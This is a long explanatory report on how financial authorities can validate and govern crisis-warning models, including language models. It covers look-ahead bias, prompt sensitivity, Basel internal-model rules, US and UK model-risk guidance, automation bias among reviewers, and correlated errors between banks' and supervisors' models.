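The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When Merrill and colleagues added one sentence to the measles data explaining that the numbers traced a communicable disease, the correlation between ability and accuracy at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. A warning that the trend might not continue made almost no difference for Covid-19 or hyperinflation. *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that the choice of prompt matters less for stronger models, so an authority should measure the effect of wording on the model it plans to use.

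*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) tests how language models' answers change with the prompt. It has several models write a supervisory review of Banco Norte, an invented Spanish bank with a capital ratio of 10.8%, from an original prompt and from altered ones. A reviewer could likewise describe one bank in ten ways, without changing any facts, and compare a model's estimates of the risk of failure. If those estimates ran from 3% to 12%, while the averages for a sound bank and a weak one differed by only four points, a single answer would depend more on the wording than on the bank. The authority could then use one standard wording or average over several versions, though averaging won't correct an error that all the versions share.

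### The models have read how past crises ended

A recursive test allows a model to use only information that was available at the forecast date. Later information cannot be removed from a language model that has already been trained on thousands of accounts of the 2008 financial crisis. Economists call the error that comes from using such information look-ahead bias.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much GPT-4o had memorized by asking it for economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. For dates before its training data ended in October 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points on the unemployment rate and 0.15 on GDP growth. For later dates, the errors were 0.26 and 0.95.

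They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% of those after it, so the instruction had no visible effect. It was right for only 40% of quarters after its real cutoff, but there were only about five of these, so that probably means two right answers. The 98.0% score for the years the model was supposed to ignore is much stronger evidence than this result.

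Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from a model's answers alone what it would have forecast without its memory. A correct answer may come from skill or recall, and even a wrong answer may repeat what forecasters believed at the time rather than be the model's own error. The bias also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. For example, a model asked to list the risks in a company's 2007 earnings call may pick out the ones that later caused damage.

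Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether language models' predictions draw on knowledge that nobody could have had at the time. They gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the text of earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it for each firm's risks in 2020. "COVID-19", a term that did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also asked a language model to predict very close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. It named the winner 70% to 80% of the time, while a forecaster who didn't know the results should do little better than chance.

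These tests can prove that a model remembers but can't prove that it doesn't. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical check that works across many forecasts:

*Y* = β₁*F* + β₂*R* + β₃(*F* × *R*) + error

Here *Y* is the outcome, *F* is the forecast and *R* measures how likely the model is to recall the answer. If β₃ is positive, forecasts are more accurate where recall is more likely, which suggests that the model is recalling answers. *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on this work, reports that for share returns, a one-standard-deviation rise in *R* increased the forecasts' effect by about a third. This link was not statistically significant after the model's training cutoff. The check needs a large sample, so it can show that a model tends to recall answers but can't rule out recall in its forecast of any one crisis.

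### Masked names, date-limited models and future questions

Removing names and dates is the easiest remedy, but it does not reliably stop a model from recognising a case. Sarkar and Vafa found that a model could name the firm in 70% of earnings-call extracts that omitted its name. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter of 2018, from a transcript without names, numbers, places or dates. A country's position in 2006 is probably just as recognisable, since few others combined a housing boom with the same growth rates and banking laws. A reviewer who changes the figures enough to prevent recognition has invented a new case, which is useful but has no known outcome.

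*Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), a study of systemic risk, shows the difficulty. It uses a language model to turn news about banks into numbers, then estimates how severe losses in the financial system could become. The language model may have read about the 2008 financial crisis, and the paper reports finding no suitable model trained only on earlier text. Masking identifying details left the main conclusion unchanged, which is mildly reassuring, but the model might have recognised the banks anyway.

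A model trained only on text from before a given date cannot have read about later events. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. All of these cutoffs fall after the global financial crisis, so none of the models allows a clean test on 2008, but the 2022 version could be tested on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

These models are also tiny by current standards, with 1.3 billion parameters each. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that larger date-limited models lose very little performance on economic tasks. But even if one of them does well, an authority that wants to use a leading commercial model would still not know how the commercial model would have done in 2007.

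A model cannot have read the answers to questions about the future. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses this kind of test, having models estimate economic indicators before their official release. The test would be slow for crises because they are rare. At one crisis per country every 43 years, the 38 OECD members would together have about nine in a decade, probably in one or two clusters. Vendors also replace their leading models within months, so a model may be obsolete before anyone can score a warning that looks 5 to 12 quarters ahead.

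The authority could start with forecasts of events that are more common than systemic crises, such as a bank missing its capital requirement, losing a tenth of its deposits in a quarter or needing emergency funding. It would record each forecast with the date, the model version and the exact prompt, and ask every new model the questions that are still open. Within two or three years, the results would show whether the models can recognise a weak bank, but not how well they predict systemic crises.

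### Models pretrained on tables and time series

Some pretrained models work with numbers instead of text. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), learned from millions of synthetic tables. Given a new table, it reads all the rows at once and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Its prediction approximates

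P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, φ) P(φ | *D*)

where *D* is the authority's data and each φ is a possible rule linking indicators to outcomes. The synthetic tables determine how plausible each rule is before the model sees any data, which is why it can do well with few cases.

Suppose only two rules are possible. A warning sign means a 50% chance of crisis under the first rule and a 10% chance under the second. The records contain one country that showed the sign, and it had a crisis. The predicted risk for the next such country is 43% if the two rules seemed equally plausible beforehand, and 24% if the first rule seemed only 10% likely. After five such countries, all with crises, the predicted risk is about 50% from either starting point. With very few cases, a good part of the prediction comes from the synthetic tables, whose designers knew nothing about the authority's banks.

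TabPFN and its successors perform less well outside the range of their data, but for crisis work they have one clear advantage over language models. A model trained only on synthetic tables can't have learned about the 2008 financial crisis, so an ordinary recursive test remains valid. The reviewer should ask whether the developers later added real tables to the training data.

Pretrained time-series models learn from real histories, so they can carry look-ahead bias, meaning that their training data may include the period they are asked to forecast. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of five such models, each trained on data up to a different year. Versions that used no data from after the forecast date could still be useful. For US share returns at a six-month horizon, the smallest Chronos model had a squared error 15% lower than that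 of a forecast based on the historical average.

Surprisingly, models trained on up to three years of data from after the forecast date had larger errors in 18 of 20 American comparisons. They had apparently learned later patterns that fitted the earlier period badly, rather than the outcomes themselves. With global training data, the effects were mixed. Chen and colleagues conclude that a validator should record the dates of the inputs and the date training ended, since a forecast from a model trained on later data is invalid even if it scores badly. The finding that later data worsens forecasts probably doesn't carry over to language models, whose training text includes plain statements of what happened.

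### Simulated depositors

Language models can also simulate people in a crisis. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), they act as depositors who belong to social networks and decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper compares their choices with laboratory experiments on people before simulating the runs on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) argues that such agents respond to the content of news, so they may sell in panic when an audit reveals a shortfall but not when a company reports a minor software bug. Each step took 45 to 90 seconds, so the paper's large experiments used simple imitations of the agents that needed a thousandth of the resources. The full comparison with conventional stress tests has not been done yet.

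Simulating people with a language model could help with the lack of data on how people react under stress. But *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* warns that the simulated people may follow theories and findings in the model's training data. For example, simulated depositors may withdraw their money in a bank run because the training data describes depositors doing so. A simulation may also match a famous experiment because the training data includes its results. To test for this, a reviewer can change the incentives, for instance by insuring every deposit in full, and check whether the simulated depositors stop withdrawing their money.

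Whether simulated agents behave like people matters less when the real actors are AI agents. A Bank of England letter of April 2026, cited in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes work with other countries' authorities on simulating how AI agents might herd in a stressed market. Those simulations need the models, instructions and limits that firms use. They can show ways a run might spread, but the share of simulations that end in a crash is not the probability of a real crash.

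### Does AI have an advantage in preventing crises?

Danielsson says in his August 2026 slides that AI has "no inherent advantages" in preventing crises, even with all the literature and data. He points out that political will is lacking, that trouble tends to develop where no one is looking, and that weaknesses build up over years, so decisions and their results are far apart in time.

The best argument for language models is that they could examine firms that supervisors don't monitor, partly because monitoring is expensive. Suppose that 5,000 small lenders and funds lie outside an authority's regular reviews, and that an analyst needs two days to read one firm's accounts. One analyst would need about 45 years to cover them all once. A language model could read the accounts every quarter and describe how each firm might fail, citing the documents. If it flagged 2% of the firms, analysts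 would have 100 to check.

For this use, the model needs to find facts that a person can verify, without having to estimate the probability of a crisis. A false alarm takes up two days of an analyst's time. A validator can test the model by planting known problems in realistic documents and counting how many it finds.

The reply has limits, because firms can use AI to look for places that supervisors don't check, and a language model can't find exposures by reading if nobody has written them down, as with much of the risk before 2008. The reply also doesn't answer Danielsson's point about political will, and supervisors can be similarly reluctant to act. They had already documented many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed, so an earlier warning from a language model might only have given them one more weakness to document.

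## Approving, restricting or refusing the model

The same test results can justify one use of a model and rule out another, because a wrong answer does more harm in some uses than in others. An authority should therefore approve particular uses of a model. It should write down what results each use requires before the developers run the tests, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a standard that they meet.

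### One model, four decisions

Suppose a central bank has a logit model that warns each year whether a banking crisis is likely within the next two years. In tests that withheld each crisis in all countries at once, the model caught 15 of 22 crises, or 68%, with a false alarm rate of 15%. If the country has a crisis every 43 years and the model does equally well there, the central bank can expect about 1.4 correct annual warnings and six false ones in that time. A warning would raise the estimated risk of a crisis within two years from under 5% to 18%.

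The staff propose four uses for it.

| Proposed use | Decision | Result that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning automatically starts a staff review of bank lending | Full use | Six false alarms would cost about 180 days of staff time in 43 years |
| A warning automatically obliges banks to send monthly data on property loans | Use within stated limits | The false alarm rate is 12% for familiar inputs and 30% for unfamiliar ones |
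| A warning raises banks' capital requirements | Advice only | The warning is useful by some officials' priorities and harmful by others' |
| During a panic, the model decides when emergency lending can stop | Refusal | In a replay of 2007–09, the check for unfamiliar inputs flagged every quarter from late 2008 |

The first use is safe as long as the central bank keeps its regular reviews, because a crisis the model misses then leaves the country no worse off than it would be without the model. If managers cancel those reviews whenever the model gives no warning, approval depends on the miss rate. The model missed 32% of crises in the tests, but with only 22 crises, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

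For the data request, the model acts alone only when its inputs resemble past ones. An analyst decides the other cases, about one in six. This limit would have achieved very little if the two false alarm rates had been 14% and 16%.

The decision on capital requirements is harder. Some officials set the weight on a missed crisis, *m*, at 0.6, and others at 0.8. The warning's usefulness is 0.37 for the first group and −0.43 for the second. A lower threshold might suit the second group but would give the first too many false alarms, so the committee should see the estimated probability and decide for itself. Even if all the officials agreed on 0.6, that would not justify raising requirements automatically, because the warning's usefulness would be almost zero if the true hit rate were 45%, the low end of its interval.

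The central bank refuses the last use because the model would produce no output just when officials needed it. The bank would have refused all four uses if the hit rate had fallen to 15% in the tests. At that rate, the model would have warned as often in quiet years as before crises, so its warnings would have contained no information.

### How bank rules restrict models when data are thin

Financial regulators have made decisions like these about banks' models for decades. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets banks use their own models to calculate some of the capital they must hold. Its *Internal models approach* sets the conditions for doing this for trading risk. A bank's model contains many risk factors, which are market prices or rates that affect the value of its trades. Each risk factor must pass a quarterly check that there are enough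 real prices for it.

A factor passes if the bank can find either 100 real prices from the previous 12 months, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. Only one price per day counts. A real price comes from an actual transaction or a quote that binds the dealer to trade, so a valuation made for collateral does not count. A small company's bond that trades once a month would fail. If a factor fails, the bank has to hold capital against the loss calculated in a stress scenario, which is usually more expensive.

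The count is crude because a bond that traded on 100 consecutive working days and then not at all for seven months would pass the second version of the test. Passing is necessary, but a supervisor can still reject the data. The Basel Committee prohibits internal models for securitised products, such as pools of mortgages.

The rule also covers crises in which trading falls so sharply that many factors fail at once. Supervisors may then treat those factors as passing, but only in extraordinary circumstances and not in a way that lowers capital requirements. An authority could apply the same principle to a warning model, so that suspending a limit in an emergency does not permit anyone to take more risk.

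The European Union adopted the same counts, which the European Banking Authority sets out in EBA (2020). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) would relax them, requiring only two prices a year from January 2027 until the end of 2029. In exchange, the model would have to allow more time for the bank to exit its position. The number of days would be 250 divided by the number of prices, rounded up to the next standard period. Ten prices would give 25 days, which rounds up to 40. For a factor that would otherwise have a ten-day period, this doubles the estimated loss, because the model scales losses with the square root of time.

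The European Commission gives competition with foreign banks as a main reason, along with the slow development of vendors that could supply more prices. Two prices a year provide almost no evidence of how a price moves, so the safety of the new rule depends almost entirely on the longer period. The same act suspends the consequences of a second test, which compares a trading desk's risk model with the bank's own pricing models, so a desk could fail the test and keep using its model. According to EBA (2026), the European Parliament and the Council were still scrutinising the act in August.

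Canada and Japan have introduced the wider Basel rules on trading risk. The United Kingdom expects to apply the standard formula from 2027 and the rules for internal models from 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a start date. Banks have shown limited enthusiasm for using internal models. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that BMO and UBS chose the standard formula. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, finds that the EU's temporary relief has done little to make European banks more enthusiastic.

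For operational risk, which includes fraud, computer failures and lawsuits, the Basel Committee gave up on internal models. Its 2004 rules had let large banks estimate the annual loss that they would exceed only once in 1,000 years. They could do this with five years of their own loss records, supplemented by other firms' losses and invented scenarios. The chance that five years contain such a loss is about 0.5%, so the answer depended mostly on the shape of the curve that the bank chose to fit. In December 2017 the Committee replaced these models with a formula based on the size of the bank's business. The formula multiplies the result by

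ln(e − 1 + (*L*/*B*)^0.8)

where *B* is the amount based on size and *L* is 15 times the bank's average annual loss over ten years. If *L* equals *B*, the multiplier is 1. If past losses are twice as high, it is 1.24, so even a bad record changes the requirement only moderately. The EU and the UK fixed the multiplier at 1, which removes past losses from the calculation.

Credit risk rules allow more modelling but require a margin of conservatism, an addition to the estimated risk that grows with the likely error. Suppose one bank had 20 defaults among 4,000 borrowers and another had two among 400. Both observe a default rate of 0.5%, but the standard error is 0.11 percentage points for the first and 0.35 for the second. If each adds one standard error, the first must use 0.61% and the second 0.85%. If a bank has had no defaults, an upper bound like Pluto and Tasche's can serve the same purpose.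 The 2017 reforms also set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for loans to companies, and stopped banks from using their own estimates of how much they would lose when a large company or another bank defaults.

All these restrictions have a drawback. A standard formula treats different banks the same way, and a bank that must hold as much capital against a safe position as against a risky one has a reason to choose the risky one. The Committee accepted this drawback where it thought the models' extra precision was mostly illusory.

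### American guidance and the gap for generative AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) appeared on 17 April 2026 and replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks' model validation since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined them in issuing it.

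The guidance divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. Validators should have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed.

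Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, the Federal Reserve suggests telling users about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also warns that even a sound model can carry high risk if misapplied, and that extending a model to a new purpose may require new analysis. These warnings address the danger of moving a model from routine filings to crises, but the guidance does not specify how many outcomes are enough for outcomes analysis, which is the main difficulty with a crisis model.

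Banks have considerable freedom in how they follow the guidance, which is most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to comply, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's crisis model built on logistic regression but not a language model used for the same purpose.

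In April, the OCC promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. On 4 November, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses a recent executive order's new term for what the law calls artificial intelligence. According to the framework, examiners can use it mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the strength of a bank's controls could depend on the consequences of failure and how much authority the system has. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

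*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This is the right distinction for crisis models, but the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

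In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model is broad enough to include AI. The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance, as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act's high-risk list does not include models that warn of banking crises.

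### Who checks the supervisors' own models

SR 26-2 applies to banks' models, so it does not require a supervisor to validate its own. The Federal Reserve has a unit that validates its stress-test models separately from the staff who build them, and a council of outside academics has advised it on validation since 2012. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing these models for public comment. Publication would help outsiders find mistakes, but it could also help banks game the models, as with the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

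The UK Treasury's *Aqua Book* advises government analysts to check models in proportion to the risk. The government produced the guidance after modelling errors forced it to cancel the award of a major rail franchise in 2012. The International Monetary Fund periodically reviews countries' financial supervision but does not approve individual models.

An authority without an independent unit could ask another country's central bank to validate its model and offer the same service in return. The visiting validators would need the power to publish their findings, or at least to report them to the authority's board. Otherwise the head of the department that built the model could ignore them.

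### What to use instead

If a model is refused, the decision still has to be made in some other way, and the alternatives also lead to mistakes. One alternative is a simple rule. *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, argues for simple rules using data on about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, was better than the official ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk, at separating banks that later failed from those that survived.

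*Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to 116 large banks, combining a few indicators in short decision trees. A bank with too little capital for its size gets a red flag at the first step, whatever its other figures. The trees predicted failure about as well as regressions that used more information. The paper finds that simple methods have the greatest advantage when data are scarce or extreme losses are relatively common.

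However, both studies test the rules mostly on one crisis, and the researchers chose the indicators after it happened. Simple rules are also easy to game. A leverage limit treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so a bank can take more risk without changing its ratio.

A central bank that refuses to let a model set capital requirements could instead use a published Basel guide, which is based on the gap between the ratio of credit to national income and that ratio's long-run trend. The suggested extra capital is zero if the gap is below two percentage points, then rises linearly to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of ten points and stays there for larger gaps. However, a long boom raises the trend, so the gap can stay low for years afterwards and hide the start of a new boom.

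Scenario exercises estimate what would happen to banks if, say, house prices fell by a third. They need no record of past crises and can show how firms would react to one another, but they work only if someone chooses a severe enough scenario. In July 2010 the EU announced that 84 of 91 banks had passed its stress test, including both participating Irish banks. Ireland asked for an international rescue four months later, largely because of its banks.

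Unlike a trained model, a committee of experts can use confidential information and settle the objectives during the crisis. But experts have a poor record on rare events. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined 153 recessions in 63 countries. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast had predicted only five of them. Committees can also discourage dissent. The International Monetary Fund's evaluation office concluded in 2011 that groupthink had contributed to the Fund's failure to warn of the global financial crisis.

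Part of the problem is that people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. A supervisor who reads the accounts of hundreds of sound banks for each failing one may have the same difficulty.

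A fair comparison tests the model against the best of these alternatives on the same past crises, with the same information. If the central bank's model detected 15 of 22 crises and the credit gap rule detected 14 with the same false alarm rate, the difference would be too small to justify the model's extra complexity. The central bank could then use the rule as a starting point and let the committee depart from it if its members record their reasons.

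### Running the model alongside existing practice

An authority can run a new model for a few years without letting it affect decisions. This trial shows whether the data arrive on time, whether staff understand the output and how often the check for unfamiliar inputs sends cases back. If the model checks filings, the trial also shows whether its answers are right, because staff can verify hundreds of flags in one reporting round.

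A trial provides very little evidence about a crisis model's accuracy. If a crisis begins on average once in 43 years, the chance that one begins during a three-year trial is about 7%. Suppose no crisis occurs and the model never gives a warning. This result is slight evidence that the model is broken, although managers may find it reassuring. A broken model that can never give a warning would always produce this result, while the central bank's model, with its false alarm rate of 15%, would produce it in only about 61% of three-year periods without a crisis if the years were independent.

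The central bank can still learn over three years how often officials disagree with the model, and why, if they write down their own estimates before seeing the model's. It should also include past crises and invented cases in the trial, because staff will see no other severe cases. Once officials start to act on the model's output, their decisions affect the comparison, so the bank should record who saw each forecast and when.

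### Do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

Giving a model an advisory role is safe only if people reject its bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found encouraging evidence in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which telephone reports to investigate. A software fault had miscalculated some inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores for some families. The researchers calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

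The staff had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, so they had information that did not depend on the faulty score. A reviewer may not have such information.

Experiments in health care have been less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they were told came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but even experts often followed wrong suggestions when they could examine the scans themselves.

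Danielsson and Uthemann worry that people check a model less as its good record grows, and older experiments give this some support. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. The volunteers noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. These were short laboratory sessions, so they don't show how an official would behave after five years of correct answers, but there is little reason to expect the official to be more vigilant.

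Having a person work with the model does not reliably improve decisions, either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve on that better result when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong. Nobody knows whether people or AI are better at tasks involving crises.

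Changing the procedure can reduce overreliance on a model. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did, but people liked them less. An authority could require officials to record their own judgement before seeing the model's advice, but only for serious decisions. If the rule slowed down every routine decision, officials would probably look for ways round it.

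An authority should also measure whether its own reviewers find errors. The share of recommendations they reject is a poor guide. Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer rejects 40. The review is valuable if 30 of those 40 were wrong, but if only two were, the reviewer has done no better than someone rejecting 40 at random. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, the authority can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and intercept them before anyone acts on them. Airport security staff are already tested in a similar way, with images of weapons inserted into X-rays of harmless bags.

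### Logs, withdrawal and dependence

To learn from a model's mistakes, an authority needs to know what inputs the model received at the time. The log for each answer should include the model version, the inputs before any later revision, the output and the result of the check for unfamiliar inputs. It should also record what the official decided, why they departed from the model's advice if they did, and what happened afterwards, so that a validator can tell a prevented crisis from a false alarm.

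The authority should decide before use what would make it suspend the model. Waiting for missed crises would take decades, so most triggers have to be changes in the conditions the model depends on. For the central bank's warning model, they could include a change in how the statistical agency measures credit, a new deposit insurance law or an input outside its past range. A language model would also need a trigger for vendor updates, which can happen without warning. Someone other than the model's owner should have the power to suspend it, since the owner may want to wait for more evidence. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may document the circumstances that require human review or suspension, and test its fallback for the more consequential uses.

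A written trigger is of little use if the authority can no longer do the work without the model. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of dependence in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four centres in Poland, doctors began to use AI to help find growths called adenomas in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed, but the doctors were experienced and the fall came within months.

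Supervisors could lose skills in the same way. An authority can guard against this by switching the model off for one reporting round a year and having staff do the work. If they take four times as long or miss errors they used to find, the authority learns how hard it would be to withdraw the model while there is still time to act. The exercise will seem wasteful in quiet years, and a manager under pressure to save money may cancel it. It should therefore be a condition of approval, with its cost counted against the savings from the model.

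Regulators have similar concerns about banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank fear that advances in AI could soon cause serious disruption, so they are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### When banks and supervisors use the same model

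A supervisor is supposed to notice what a bank has missed. Suppose each overlooks a certain kind of danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both overlook it 4% of the time. In general, if each has a miss rate *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the two institutions' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss the same case is 12%. If both accept the same model's answer, the correlation is 1 and the chance is 20%, so the supervisor's check adds nothing. Neither institution would see the problem, because its own validation would still show a 20% miss rate.

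The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider how common assumptions, data or methods could cause several of their models to fail together, but it does not ask them to compare their models with those of other banks or of their supervisors. A single bank could hardly make that comparison, but a supervisor could if it required each bank to report which vendor's model it uses for which decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that the rules on outside suppliers are already under review.

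Buying from a different vendor may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

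A supervisor should therefore test whether its own model shares blind spots with the models that the largest banks use. It can run all of them on the same invented banks, some with hidden weaknesses, and count the weaknesses that every model misses. To find such weaknesses in real banks, it needs a different method, such as having an inspector read the loan files before seeing any model's output.
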